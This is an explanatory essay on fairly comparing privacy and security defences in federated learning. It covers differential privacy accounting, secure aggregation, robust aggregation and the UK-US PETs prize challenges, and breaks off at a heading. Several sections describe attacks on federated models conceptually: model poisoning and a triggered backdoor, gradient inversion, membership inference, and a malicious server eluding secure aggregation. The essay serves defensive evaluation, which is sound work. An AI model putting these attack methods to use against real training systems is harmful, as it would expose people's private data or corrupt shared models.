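# How to compare privacy and security defences in federated learning fairly

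## Federated learning, its attackers and its defences

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions holding them. A phone or a hospital downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A central server combines the changes from many participants into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google later used federated learning to train parts of Gboard, its Android keyboard. Apple built a similar system for Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks have trained shared models on medical records and fraud data.

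Keeping data with the clients does not make them private. A footnote in the 2016 paper gives the example of a text model with one input per vocabulary word. A client's gradient can be non-zero for exactly the words its owner has typed, so the update reveals those words. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, 2024) surveys later attacks and concludes that updates leak private data in a wide variety of settings. Federated learning also creates a security problem, because the server never receives the data and so cannot check whether a participant trained on them honestly.

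### One round of training

The participants are called clients, and one exchange between them and the server is a round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the server selects clients that meet its conditions (a phone might have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi). Those clients download the current model weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects the updates, or only their total, and may drop clients that take too long. Finally, it applies the combined update to the model.

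Suppose client k holds nₖ examples, all clients in the round together hold n, and Fₖ(w) is the average loss, or prediction error, of a model with weights w on client k's data. In the simpler algorithm, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ), the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server takes one step the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Clients with more data count for more. FedAvg, the algorithm most systems use, lets each client take many steps before it reports. Client k splits its data into batches of B examples and goes through them E times, applying w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b) for every batch b, where ℓ is the loss on that batch. The server then averages the finished models:

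wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wᵏₜ₊₁

A client with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 20 × 600 / 50 = 240 steps before each upload. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg with one pass and the whole local dataset as one batch. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent, which matters because communication is usually the bottleneck. In FedAvg, each client contributes its update, the difference Δₖ = wᵏₜ₊₁ − wₜ.

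Clients' data also differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. One person's typing is a poor sample of everyone's, so client k's loss Fₖ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients.

Two settings have little in common beyond this algorithm. Cross-device training runs on phones and similar hardware, cross-silo training on the servers of a few organisations. Avent and colleagues give these typical figures:

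| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all |
| Availability | a fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out mid-round | almost always |
| How often one client takes part | probably once per training task | possibly every round |

The sampling rate, q, is the share of all clients that take part in a round. If 1,000 phones out of 10 million take part, q is 0.0001; if all 20 hospitals in a group take part, q is 1. An attacker who controls one of the phones will probably never get into a round, whereas an attacker who controls one of the hospitals supplies a twentieth of every combined update. A defence that looks adequate in one setting may therefore be ineffective or unnecessary in the other.

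### Who might attack

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they see, what they know and what they can change. The mildest attacker at the server is an honest-but-curious operator, who follows the protocol but stores every message and analyses it afterwards. A malicious operator also departs from the protocol. For instance, they could fill a round with 999 invented clients and one real one, then subtract the 999 known updates from the total to recover the real client's update.

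Clients can be curious too. Each client receives the model in every round it joins, so it may hold and compare several intermediate versions. An outsider has access only to the final model. That access is black-box if the outsider can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and white-box if they also have the weights, for example after breaking into a phone that stores the model.

Other attackers want to damage the model rather than learn about anyone's data. They control some clients and send poisoned updates. In data poisoning, they alter the clients' training data and let the normal training program run. In model poisoning, they write the update themselves, which gives them more freedom. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 50 papers on defences, describes model poisoning as much the stronger threat.

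Untargeted poisoning aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a small visual mark on training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels green cars as birds whenever the mark appears. An evaluation that reports only overall accuracy will miss this attack. The two categories can overlap, since a backdoor that targets a feature shared by every test image has the same effect as an untargeted attack.

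### What an attacker can learn

In reconstruction, also called gradient inversion, an attacker tries to rebuild training data from a client's update. The attacker starts from a random input, computes the update it would have caused, and adjusts the input until that update matches the one the client sent. Several groups have recovered clients' images this way, though *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes worst-case demonstrations from what an attacker could do under realistic conditions.

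Membership inference only tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a clinic's patient records, the answer alone may disclose a diagnosis. Many such attacks, including the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA, exploit the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on.

Two rates describe how well the attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. An attack that flags 50 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%. It misses most members, but 50 of the 51 records it flags are members.

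### Hiding single updates: secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel out in the sum.

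For example, suppose three clients have updates 5, 8 and 2 and calculate modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 17, and clients 2 and 3 share 66. Client 1 sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62. Client 2 sends 8 − 40 + 66 = 34. Client 3 sends 2 − 17 − 66 = −81, which is 19 modulo 100. Each message on its own looks like a random number, but the masks cancel when the messages are added. The total is 62 + 34 + 19 = 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the true sum of the updates.

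If client 1 loses its connection before it sends anything, the server has 34 + 19 = 53, and the masks 40 and 17 no longer cancel. Every client therefore gives the others shares of its secrets beforehand, so that the server can rebuild the missing masks if enough clients remain. Here it gets 53 + 40 + 17 = 110, or 10 modulo 100. This is the sum of the remaining clients' values, 8 and 2. Each client also adds a private mask, which keeps its value hidden if its message arrives after the server has rebuilt the shared masks. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the devices and less than doubles the traffic.

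Secure aggregation does not limit what can be learned from the exact sum the server receives in every round or from the finished model once it is public.

### Limiting what the result reveals: differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A randomised training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

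P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, preferably below one divided by the number of units in the dataset.

The differential privacy inequality bounds every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If S is the set of models that lead the attacker to flag a given record, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. At an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε = 1 caps the TPR at about 0.27% and ε = 4.6 caps it at about 10%. At ε = 8 the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer limits the TPR at that FPR, though an attack with a TPR near 100% may not exist.

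The usual way to train with DP is DP-SGD, by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. At each step it draws a random batch, computes a separate gradient g for each record and clips it, which means shrinking it if it is longer than a threshold C:

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Clipping with C = 1 shortens the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. DP-SGD then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. Clipping ensures that one record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to blur a shift of that size. Without clipping, the noise would give no privacy guarantee, because a gradient can be of any length. Software called an accountant computes the total privacy budget ε over all steps.

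DP-SGD protects single records, which may not be enough in federated learning. Someone who types the same password forty times, for example, has put it into forty records. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) therefore applied clipping and noise at the client level. In their DP-FedAvg, each client clips its whole update Δₖ after local training, and the server adds noise to the average of the clipped updates. D and D′ now differ by everything one client holds. The privacy unit is the record or client by which D and D′ differ, and an ε has no clear meaning unless that unit is specified.

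"Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models" reports results on a public dataset of text from 763,430 users. Ordinary training reached 17.5% accuracy at predicting the next word after 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. The private version reached the same accuracy with (4.6, 10⁻⁹)-DP, but took 4,980 rounds with about 5,000 users each, roughly 60 times the computation. A comparison that held the number of users per round equal would have found a much worse private model, and one based only on accuracy would have missed the extra computation.

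### Who adds the noise

In central DP the server adds the noise, so users have to trust its operator to add it. In local DP every client adds enough noise to hide its own contribution before sending anything, so nobody needs to trust the server. In distributed DP each client adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server can recover only their sum, which already contains enough noise.

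The loss in accuracy depends on how random noise adds up. Suppose that hiding one client among 1,000 takes noise of standard deviation s on the sum. Under central DP, the server adds that amount. Under local DP, each client has to add about s, and the 1,000 independent draws give the sum a standard deviation of √1000 · s, about 32 times as much. Under distributed DP, each client adds s/√1000, about 3% of s, and the total is s again, but the privacy guarantee then depends on the cryptography being secure and on the other clients adding their share of the noise.

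Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* that central and local DP also have different definitions. Central DP compares two neighbouring datasets, whereas local DP requires that any two possible inputs from one client produce similar messages. So ε = 4 is a much stronger guarantee under local DP than under central DP, and a table that ranks central and local methods together by ε is misleading.

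Deployed defences do not always fit the definitions neatly. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with central DP, at ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a text-selection feature, Google used distributed DP with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee, and relied on tests of whether the model had memorised planted secrets. The text-selection defence is therefore empirical, because it rests on tests against attacks and not on a proof.

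Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gboard system in which phones no longer compute gradients. Instead, they upload their training data once, encrypted, to trusted execution environments, which are server hardware that shields a running program from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and they train with central DP, so outsiders can check that the noise is added. In 2019, Avent and colleagues had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware, because a break-in would expose more than it would with gradients. The new system accepts that greater exposure in exchange for a privacy guarantee that others can verify, and it also achieved better accuracy at smaller privacy budgets.

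### Limiting what dishonest clients can do: robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the server's averaging step with a rule that limits the effect of dishonest updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker who knows the other updates can set any weighted average of the updates to any value they choose.

For example, four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for one weight of the model. These values sum to 4.4, and their mean is 1.1. A fifth client that wants the mean of all five values to be −3 sends 5 × (−3) − 4.4 = −19.4.

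The median, the middle of the five values, is 1.0. The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a fraction β at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2 it drops −19.4 and 1.5 and returns (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 ≈ 0.97. Both rules work on each weight separately, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves upper bounds on their error. The error is not zero, partly because the trimmed mean discards an honest client's 1.5 along with the attack. If the attacker had sent an inconspicuous 0.7 instead, the trimmed mean would still have been 0.97.

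Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's entire update. For n clients, of whom the server expects at most f to be malicious, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so two neighbours count. The value 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the next best, 1.1, scores 0.10, and −19.4 scores over 800, so Krum returns 1.0. Krum counts only near neighbours because attackers can collude. If all distances counted, one attacker could send a far-off value to drag the centre away, and a second could send a value at the new centre and be selected. The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n.

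Some later rules weight each update by how trustworthy it looks. Others shrink any update above a certain length, which is the same clipping that DP-FedAvg uses for privacy.

The proofs for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Clients in federated learning do not, and an honest hospital with unusual patients can send updates that look just like an attacker's. So these rules are closer to empirical defences there than their theorems suggest. They must also compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

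## Deciding what can be compared and what to hold equal

Before training any models, the evaluator has to decide which defences can be compared in one table, and then what to keep the same for all of them. The first decision is difficult for privacy defences because their designers promise different kinds of protection.

### Three kinds of claim

Differential privacy comes with a proved limit on leakage, so ε works as a ceiling. The real leak may be much smaller.

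Secure aggregation and encryption hide messages. Their designers claim that a particular party cannot read a particular message unless the cryptography is broken, but they make no claim about what that party does see.

An empirical defence is supported only by test results. These give a lower bound on what it leaks, since a better attack may extract more than the best one so far.

An upper bound on leakage, a lower bound on leakage and a statement about who can read which message do not fit on one scale. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the rules of a UK competition for private federated learning, tried to put the first two on the same scale. It asked teams to report accuracy under strong, moderate and weak privacy, and suggested two definitions of each level. Moderate meant ε ≈ 1, or a membership inference advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) of at most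 0.1. Weak meant ε ≈ 5, or an advantage of at most 0.2.

With a negligible δ, the largest advantage that a given ε permits is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. An attack with an advantage of 0.2 proves only that ε is at least ln(1.2/0.8) ≈ 0.41. The label "weak" therefore means something different for a model with a guarantee of ε = 5 than for a model on which an attack reached 0.2. The mismatch does little harm within one team's report, and the rules told teams to use the strongest definition that applied to them. Across teams it would probably favour the empirical defences, since a model trained with DP often leaks less to actual attacks than its ε allows, and that extra protection has lowered its accuracy.

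### One attacker for every defence

The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), divides attacks into those on the updates sent during training and those on the finished model. A defence can be excellent against one and useless against the other:

| What the attacker sees | Plain averaging | Secure aggregation only | Central DP only | Distributed DP |
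|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server operator | every update | the exact sum | every update | the noisy sum |
| Outsider with the final model | a model with no proved limit | the same model | a model with a proved limit | a model with a proved limit |

Secure aggregation protects far better than central DP against the server operator but does nothing against the outsider, so the result of a comparison depends on which of the two the evaluator tests. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) calls the confidentiality of secure aggregation strictly weaker than that of DP. That is fair for the outsider but not for the operator, who under central DP reads every raw update before adding the noise.

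An evaluation can also use an attacker that the defence beats by construction. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a membership inference test on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The attack's precision was about 61% to 70% against plain federated averaging and about 50%, no better than guessing, against secure aggregation. But the attacker saw only a single client's masked message, which is random by design, and not the sum, which the server also holds.

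Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how much the sum of client updates reveals about one client's update. Their server operator follows the protocol, sees the exact total of one round and tries to tell which of two candidate updates a certain client sent. The other clients' updates act as noise, and the operator learns what that noise looks like by simulating the training 25,000 times on similar data. The operator then subtracts each candidate from the total and checks which remainder looks more like a sum of ordinary updates.

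The experiments had 100 clients, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. They used a single-layer network with 210 weights on Adult (a table of 30,162 personal records) or 7,850 weights on EMNIST Digits (280,000 images of handwritten digits). On Adult, the operator could reach a TPR of 99.5% at an FPR of 0.5%. By the DP inequality, that rules out any ε below ln(0.995/0.005) ≈ 5.3 at a negligible δ. Going from 60 participating clients to 90 barely improved privacy, and the larger model gave the operator even lower error rates.

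The size of the model matters because every weight carries a small clue and the clues add up. Ngo and colleagues measure the gap between the two most distinguishable updates in units of the noise, and show that it is at least

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

for d weights and n other clients, if there is a common limit on the length of updates. If the noise is Gaussian, an operator who balances the two kinds of error is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At Δ = 1 that is 31%, which is at least some protection. Getting Δ down to 1 takes n ≥ 4d, so 840 other clients for the model with 210 weights and 31,400 for the one with 7,850. Even a cross-device round of 5,000 clients falls well short of the second figure, and most models people care about are far larger than 7,850 weights.

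The experiment does not show that an operator can recover a typical phone's data from the sum. The operator had to know both candidates in advance, and the researchers searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart. A real operator is rarely in that position. However, the attack used only the first round, and later rounds would have given the operator more information. I think the result is enough to show that secure aggregation alone gives nothing like a DP guarantee.

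The attack in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, needs no candidates. It lists the words that people typed into Gboard, whose next-word model has a vocabulary of 9,502 words. The model's final layer includes a bias, one adjustable number per word, and the gradient of a word's bias is negative only if somebody typed that word. In experiments on sentences from Stack Exchange, secure aggregation gave no extra protection against this attack, though the summed gradient does not show who typed which word. Without the bias, the attack became less accurate as more clients joined the round, which is a reason to hold the model's architecture equal as well as the attacker.

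All of this assumes an operator who follows the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many users take part, even if the cryptography is perfect. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients run statistical checks on the model they receive before training on it, and argues that the known attacks are then not a serious threat. If that is right, the checks are part of the defence, and the evaluator has to include them in the test. The checks also don't protect against an operator who only reads the sums.

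Papers from 2026 disagree about how much privacy the aggregated sum provides. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) argues that aggregated gradients obscure individual contributions, an assumption that Ngo and colleagues tested and found inadequate. *FPLIER* (2026), a system for genomic data, treats secure aggregation and DP as answers to different threats, and relies on secure aggregation plus tests for settings that seem safe. The best model for a comparison is *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026). It runs the same membership attack against four things the system might reveal, including each site's own summary, which the server sees without secure aggregation, and the merged summary, which the server sees with secure aggregation.

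### Fixing privacy or fixing usefulness

Once every defence faces the same attacker, there are two sound ways to compare them. One is an equal-privacy comparison, in which the evaluator gives every defence the same ε and δ for the same privacy unit and compares accuracy. This works well among DP methods, although it takes some care to ensure that their ε values are comparable.

Defences without an ε cannot be included in a comparison based on ε. Setting ε = ∞ for them implies that they give no protection, and estimating ε from an attack gives a lower bound, whereas the other methods' values are upper bounds. The estimate of 5.3 for secure aggregation came from a strong attack. A poorly designed one might have given 1, making the defence look better only because the attack was weaker.

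In an equal-usefulness comparison, the evaluator picks a target accuracy, perhaps two points below that of the unprotected model, tunes every defence to reach it, and then runs the same attacks on all the resulting models. Accuracy can be measured on held-out data, so it really is equal across the defences, and the attacks can be run on any model, whether or not it has a formal privacy guarantee (ε). Differentially private (DP) methods can be compared in the same way, even with so little noise that their guarantee is meaningless. A properly tuned DP-SGD baseline with that little noise belongs in the comparison.

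The ranking holds only for the attacks the evaluator ran. It also doesn't account for privacy proofs, so the evaluator should still report any ε alongside the attack results. Comparing accuracy at equal measured leakage instead would favour the defences tuned hardest against the particular attack, and two defences that leak equally under one attack may leak very different amounts under another.

Which method performs better can depend on the chosen design and level. In the example below, which uses invented accuracies, A and B are two DP methods with the same δ and privacy unit, and the model without protection reaches 90%.

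| ε (invented example) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 77% |
| 4 | 83% | 84% |
| 8 | 84% | 88% |

At equal privacy (ε = 1), A is eight points ahead. At equal usefulness (84%), B is ahead because it needs only ε = 4, while A needs ε = 8. The two curves cross somewhere between ε = 2 and ε = 4, and the comparisons fall on opposite sides of the crossing. The inventor of A could therefore publish the first result and the inventor of B the second without either writing anything false. Reporting the whole curves lets a hospital that must have ε ≤ 1 and a company that must have 84% each see which defence meets its requirement better. A third defence that reaches 84% but has no ε has no row in the table, but the evaluator can still attack it alongside A at ε = 8 and B at ε = 4.

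### A test case: the UK-US prize challenges

In 2022 and 2023 the British and American governments ran parallel competitions for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in federated learning. In one track, teams detected suspicious payments in synthetic data from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and from banks. In the other, they predicted infections in a simulated population of Virginia.

All entries faced one threat profile. In the payments track, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) describes attackers from honest-but-curious to malicious, at the server and among the clients, both during training and after release. Each team submitted a private federated model and an ordinary centralised one. The organisers trained both on data that the teams had not seen, on identical virtual hardware, and ruled out secure enclaves and other special hardware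 to keep the baseline fair. Judges then gave up to 100 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Privacy: leakage at a fixed accuracy, and clear evidence for the guarantees | 35 |
| Accuracy: absolute, and relative to the centralised model at a fixed leakage | 20 |
| Efficiency and scalability | 20 |
| Usability and explainability | 10 |
| Innovation | 10 |
| Adaptability to other uses | 5 |

An entry also had to meet a minimum for both privacy and accuracy before it could score on anything else. NIST, the US standards institute that co-sponsored the American side, used the same points in its *Competition Rules* (2022).

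The rubric contains both designs. As an example of a privacy score, the brief suggests the smallest ε at which the private model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, stays within a fixed distance of the centralised model's. Each team supplied its own centralised model, so a weaker one lowers the target. If the permitted loss is 0.05, a team whose centralised model scores 0.80 has to reach 0.75, while a team with a poorly built one that scores 0.70 has to reach only 0.65 and can add more noise. The points for absolute accuracy reduce this advantage, and the UK rules required teams to justify their baseline.

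The finalists then went to red teams, independent groups of researchers who tried to break them. On the American side, according to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*, seven teams completed an entry for the payments track, of which four went forward, and four completed one for the pandemic track, of which three went forward. Each red team attacked up to five entries. DrivenData's *Problem Description* lists what the red teams received, including source code, trained models and every recorded message between clients and server. Judges scored the attacks on effectiveness (40 points), realism (30), generality (20) and innovation (10), and revised the entries' scores based on the results.

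Dekoninck and Dimitrov, whose team won the American red-team prize, report in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (2023) that they significantly compromised every system they evaluated. They also found faults that were not privacy breaches and that an attack success rate alone would have hidden. Some entries were fairly secure only because they behaved much like random models, and for others a simpler mechanism gave a better trade-off.

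The winner of the American pandemic track shows how much the design of a comparison matters. Liu and Smith (2023) explain in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* that their team chose ε > 500 and treated the noise as an empirical protection. An equal-privacy comparison at any normal ε would have excluded that setting, but it won this track, where several red teams attacked it.

The competition still did not test every entry against the same attacker. An attack's effectiveness depended on how completely it broke the entry's own privacy claims, so teams that claimed less gave the red teams less to break. Red teams also attacked different sets of entries. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and the American organisers kept the judges' scores private, so outsiders cannot check how much the attacks changed the ranking. The public DrivenData *Leaderboard* orders teams by accuracy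 alone, with a note that this is not the final result.

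## Setting the same privacy budget

In a table comparing defences, ε = 4 in one row often doesn't mean the same as ε = 4 in the next, because ε depends on choices that differ between papers and aren't always stated. In the example below, the same noise, data and algorithm give values of ε from 0.34 to 17.9.

### One run, five values of ε

Take a run of 100 rounds in which every client takes part every time. Each client clips its update to length C, and the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10C to the sum. Privacy depends on how far one client can shift the sum relative to the noise. Call that ratio μ. In one round it is C/10C = 0.1. Over several rounds with independent noise the squares of the ratios add up, so the whole run has μ = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. For Gaussian noise, an exact formula links μ to the privacy budget:

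δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Solving it for ε gives these values:

| What the reported ε covers | δ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, one client added or removed | 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 |
| Whole run, one client added or removed | 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 |
| Whole run, one client's data replaced | 10⁻⁵ | 10.0 |
| One round, one client added or removed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.34 |
| Whole run plus nine tuning runs with the same noise | 10⁻⁵ | 17.9 |

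A smaller δ is a stricter requirement, so the same run needs a larger ε to meet it. Researchers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so ε values from different datasets rarely share a δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 compared with 1.31).

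The neighbouring relation defines which two datasets the guarantee compares. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has an extra client, who can move the sum by at most C. Under replacement, one client's data change, and the new update may point in the opposite direction to the old one, so the sum can move by 2C and μ doubles. According to a footnote in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), replacement doubles ε for the variant of DP used there. In our example, at a fixed δ of 10⁻⁵, ε more than doubles, from 4.4 to 10.0. A third relation, zero-out, keeps the number of clients fixed and sets one client's update to zero. The sum again moves by at most C, so for the plain Gaussian noise in this example, zero-out gives the same ε as add-or-remove.

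Tuning also uses up the privacy budget. If the evaluator trains ten versions of the model on the same clients to find good settings, all ten depend on their data, and μ rises to √10 ≈ 3.16. The 17.9 in the table is the ε for publishing all ten models. Publishing only the best one gives a smaller ε, but still a larger one than a single run would, because the choice among them also depends on private data. Tuning on public data does not add to ε. Papers often report only the ε of the final run, which can be acceptable in a comparison if every method had the same number of unreported tuning runs, but is unfair if the new method had fifty and the baseline had one.

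### Whose data, and who adds the noise

The privacy unit matters more than anything in the table. Suppose μ = 0.1 for a single record, which gives ε = 0.34. Someone whose password is in forty records can shift the sum up to forty times as far, so for that person μ is up to 4 and ε is up to about 24. A record-level ε of 0.34 and a client-level ε of 4 do not belong in the same column, because the smaller number may well be the weaker guarantee.

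The unit can also be narrower than a record. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) criticises methods that get a small ε by leaving the features out of the budget. A model could then reveal a patient's age or health data without this counting towards ε. It also argues that papers often reach a lower ε by changing the accounting rather than by making the algorithm more private.

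It also gives a rule for converting between local and central noise. If n participants use the same clipping bound and noise scale, a local budget of ε for each of them corresponds to a central budget of about ε/√n. With 100 clients, a local ε of 10 is a central ε of about 1. In the same run, the ε of 10 applies to the server operator, who sees each client's message, and the ε of 1 applies to someone who sees only the sum or the model made from it. A paper that reports 10 for a local baseline and 1 for its own central method may therefore be comparing methods with equal amounts of noise.

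In distributed DP, the privacy budget also depends on how many clients finish the round. If a third of them drop out, their shares of the noise are missing, and the standard deviation of the total noise falls to √(2/3) ≈ 82% of its planned value. In the example, this raises μ from 1 to 1.22 and ε from 4.4 to about 5.5. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the cautious remedy of having each client add enough noise to meet the target even if only the minimum number of clients that secure aggregation accepts finish the round. The table should report the budget for that minimum number.

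### Totals hidden behind small values

The ε of 0.34 in the table is correct for one round, but the server sees all 100. Reporting ε for a single round is most tempting in local schemes, where ε per message is easiest to compute. With Gaussian noise, the total grows relatively slowly, from 0.34 to 4.4 over the 100 rounds. If the proof for each round gives plain ε-DP with no δ, the simplest rule is to add the values, which gives 34. The example assumes that every client takes part in every round. Sampling clients at random each round would lower the total.

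The ε of a local scheme can also apply to each parameter rather than to the whole update. Suppose each client clips every weight of its update separately and adds enough Gaussian noise to give each one ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, or μ = 0.27. An attacker sees all the weights, so for a small model of 7,850 weights the total is μ = 0.27 × √7850 ≈ 24. After a single round ε is roughly 390, which is too large to give meaningful protection against any attack.

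The correct method is to clip the whole update to a fixed maximum length and calibrate the noise to that length. If a paper on a local scheme reports good accuracy for a large model at a single-digit ε, the evaluator should check the sensitivity stated in the proof, which is the greatest distance that one client's data can move the message. If that distance is for a single weight, the ε for the whole update is larger than the reported one by a factor that grows with the size of the model.

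### What a single pair leaves out

Even if everything above matches, two methods with the same (ε, δ) may protect people differently, because one pair is only one point on a method's privacy profile. The profile, δ(ε), gives the smallest δ that the training procedure satisfies for each ε. The trade-off curve contains the same information in terms of attacks. For each FPR, it gives the lowest false negative rate (one minus the TPR) that any membership attack can reach.

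Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, plot the privacy profiles of two DP-SGD settings with different noise and sampling rates. Both settings satisfy (4.00, 0.08)-DP, but their profiles differ everywhere else. A δ of 0.08 is far too large for real use, but the same thing can happen in ordinary training. An engineer who enlarges the batches to fill the GPU memory, then raises the noise until the computed ε matches the old one, has changed the guarantee at every point except the one they checked. The federated equivalent would be a server that takes more clients per round and adds more noise to keep the same ε. Earlier experiments that Kaissis and colleagues cite found that runs calibrated to the same (ε, δ) pair resisted reconstruction attacks to different degrees.

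If one method's trade-off curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is more private against every attacker, but if the curves cross, as they often do, neither method is. For that case, Kaissis and colleagues define the Δ-divergence as the smallest distance the first method's curve must move down and to the left to lie entirely below the second's. It equals the largest drop in the attacker's error rate that could result from choosing the second method over the first. A value of 0.05 means that this choice could lower the error rate by up to five percentage points.

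An (ε, δ) pair can omit much of a run's privacy guarantee, as an example analysed by Gomez and colleagues shows. A 40-layer network is trained centrally on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 steps of DP-SGD and a budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At an FPR of 10%, the pair alone allows a TPR of up to 99.95%, so it guarantees only that an attacker misses about one member in 2,000. The full trade-off curve of the same run limits the TPR to 61%. The same mathematics applies to DP-FedAvg, with clients in place of records and rounds in place of steps.

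The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data, and critics took this as a sign of weak protection. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, reproduced the figure by adding rounded values for the separate components, each converted from zero-concentrated DP, a variant suited to Gaussian noise. They then calculated the plain ε (with δ = 0) that would limit the attacker exactly as much as the original guarantee does at a given FPR. This ε is 4.25 at an FPR of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%.

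The value of 4.25 at an FPR of 1% limits an attack's TPR to e^4.25 × 1% ≈ 70%, while the published pair allows practically 100%. The census guarantee is therefore much stronger than 19.61 implies, though a cap of 70% is still not strong. At FPRs of 5% and 10%, the caps are around 95% and 96%.

### Gaussian DP

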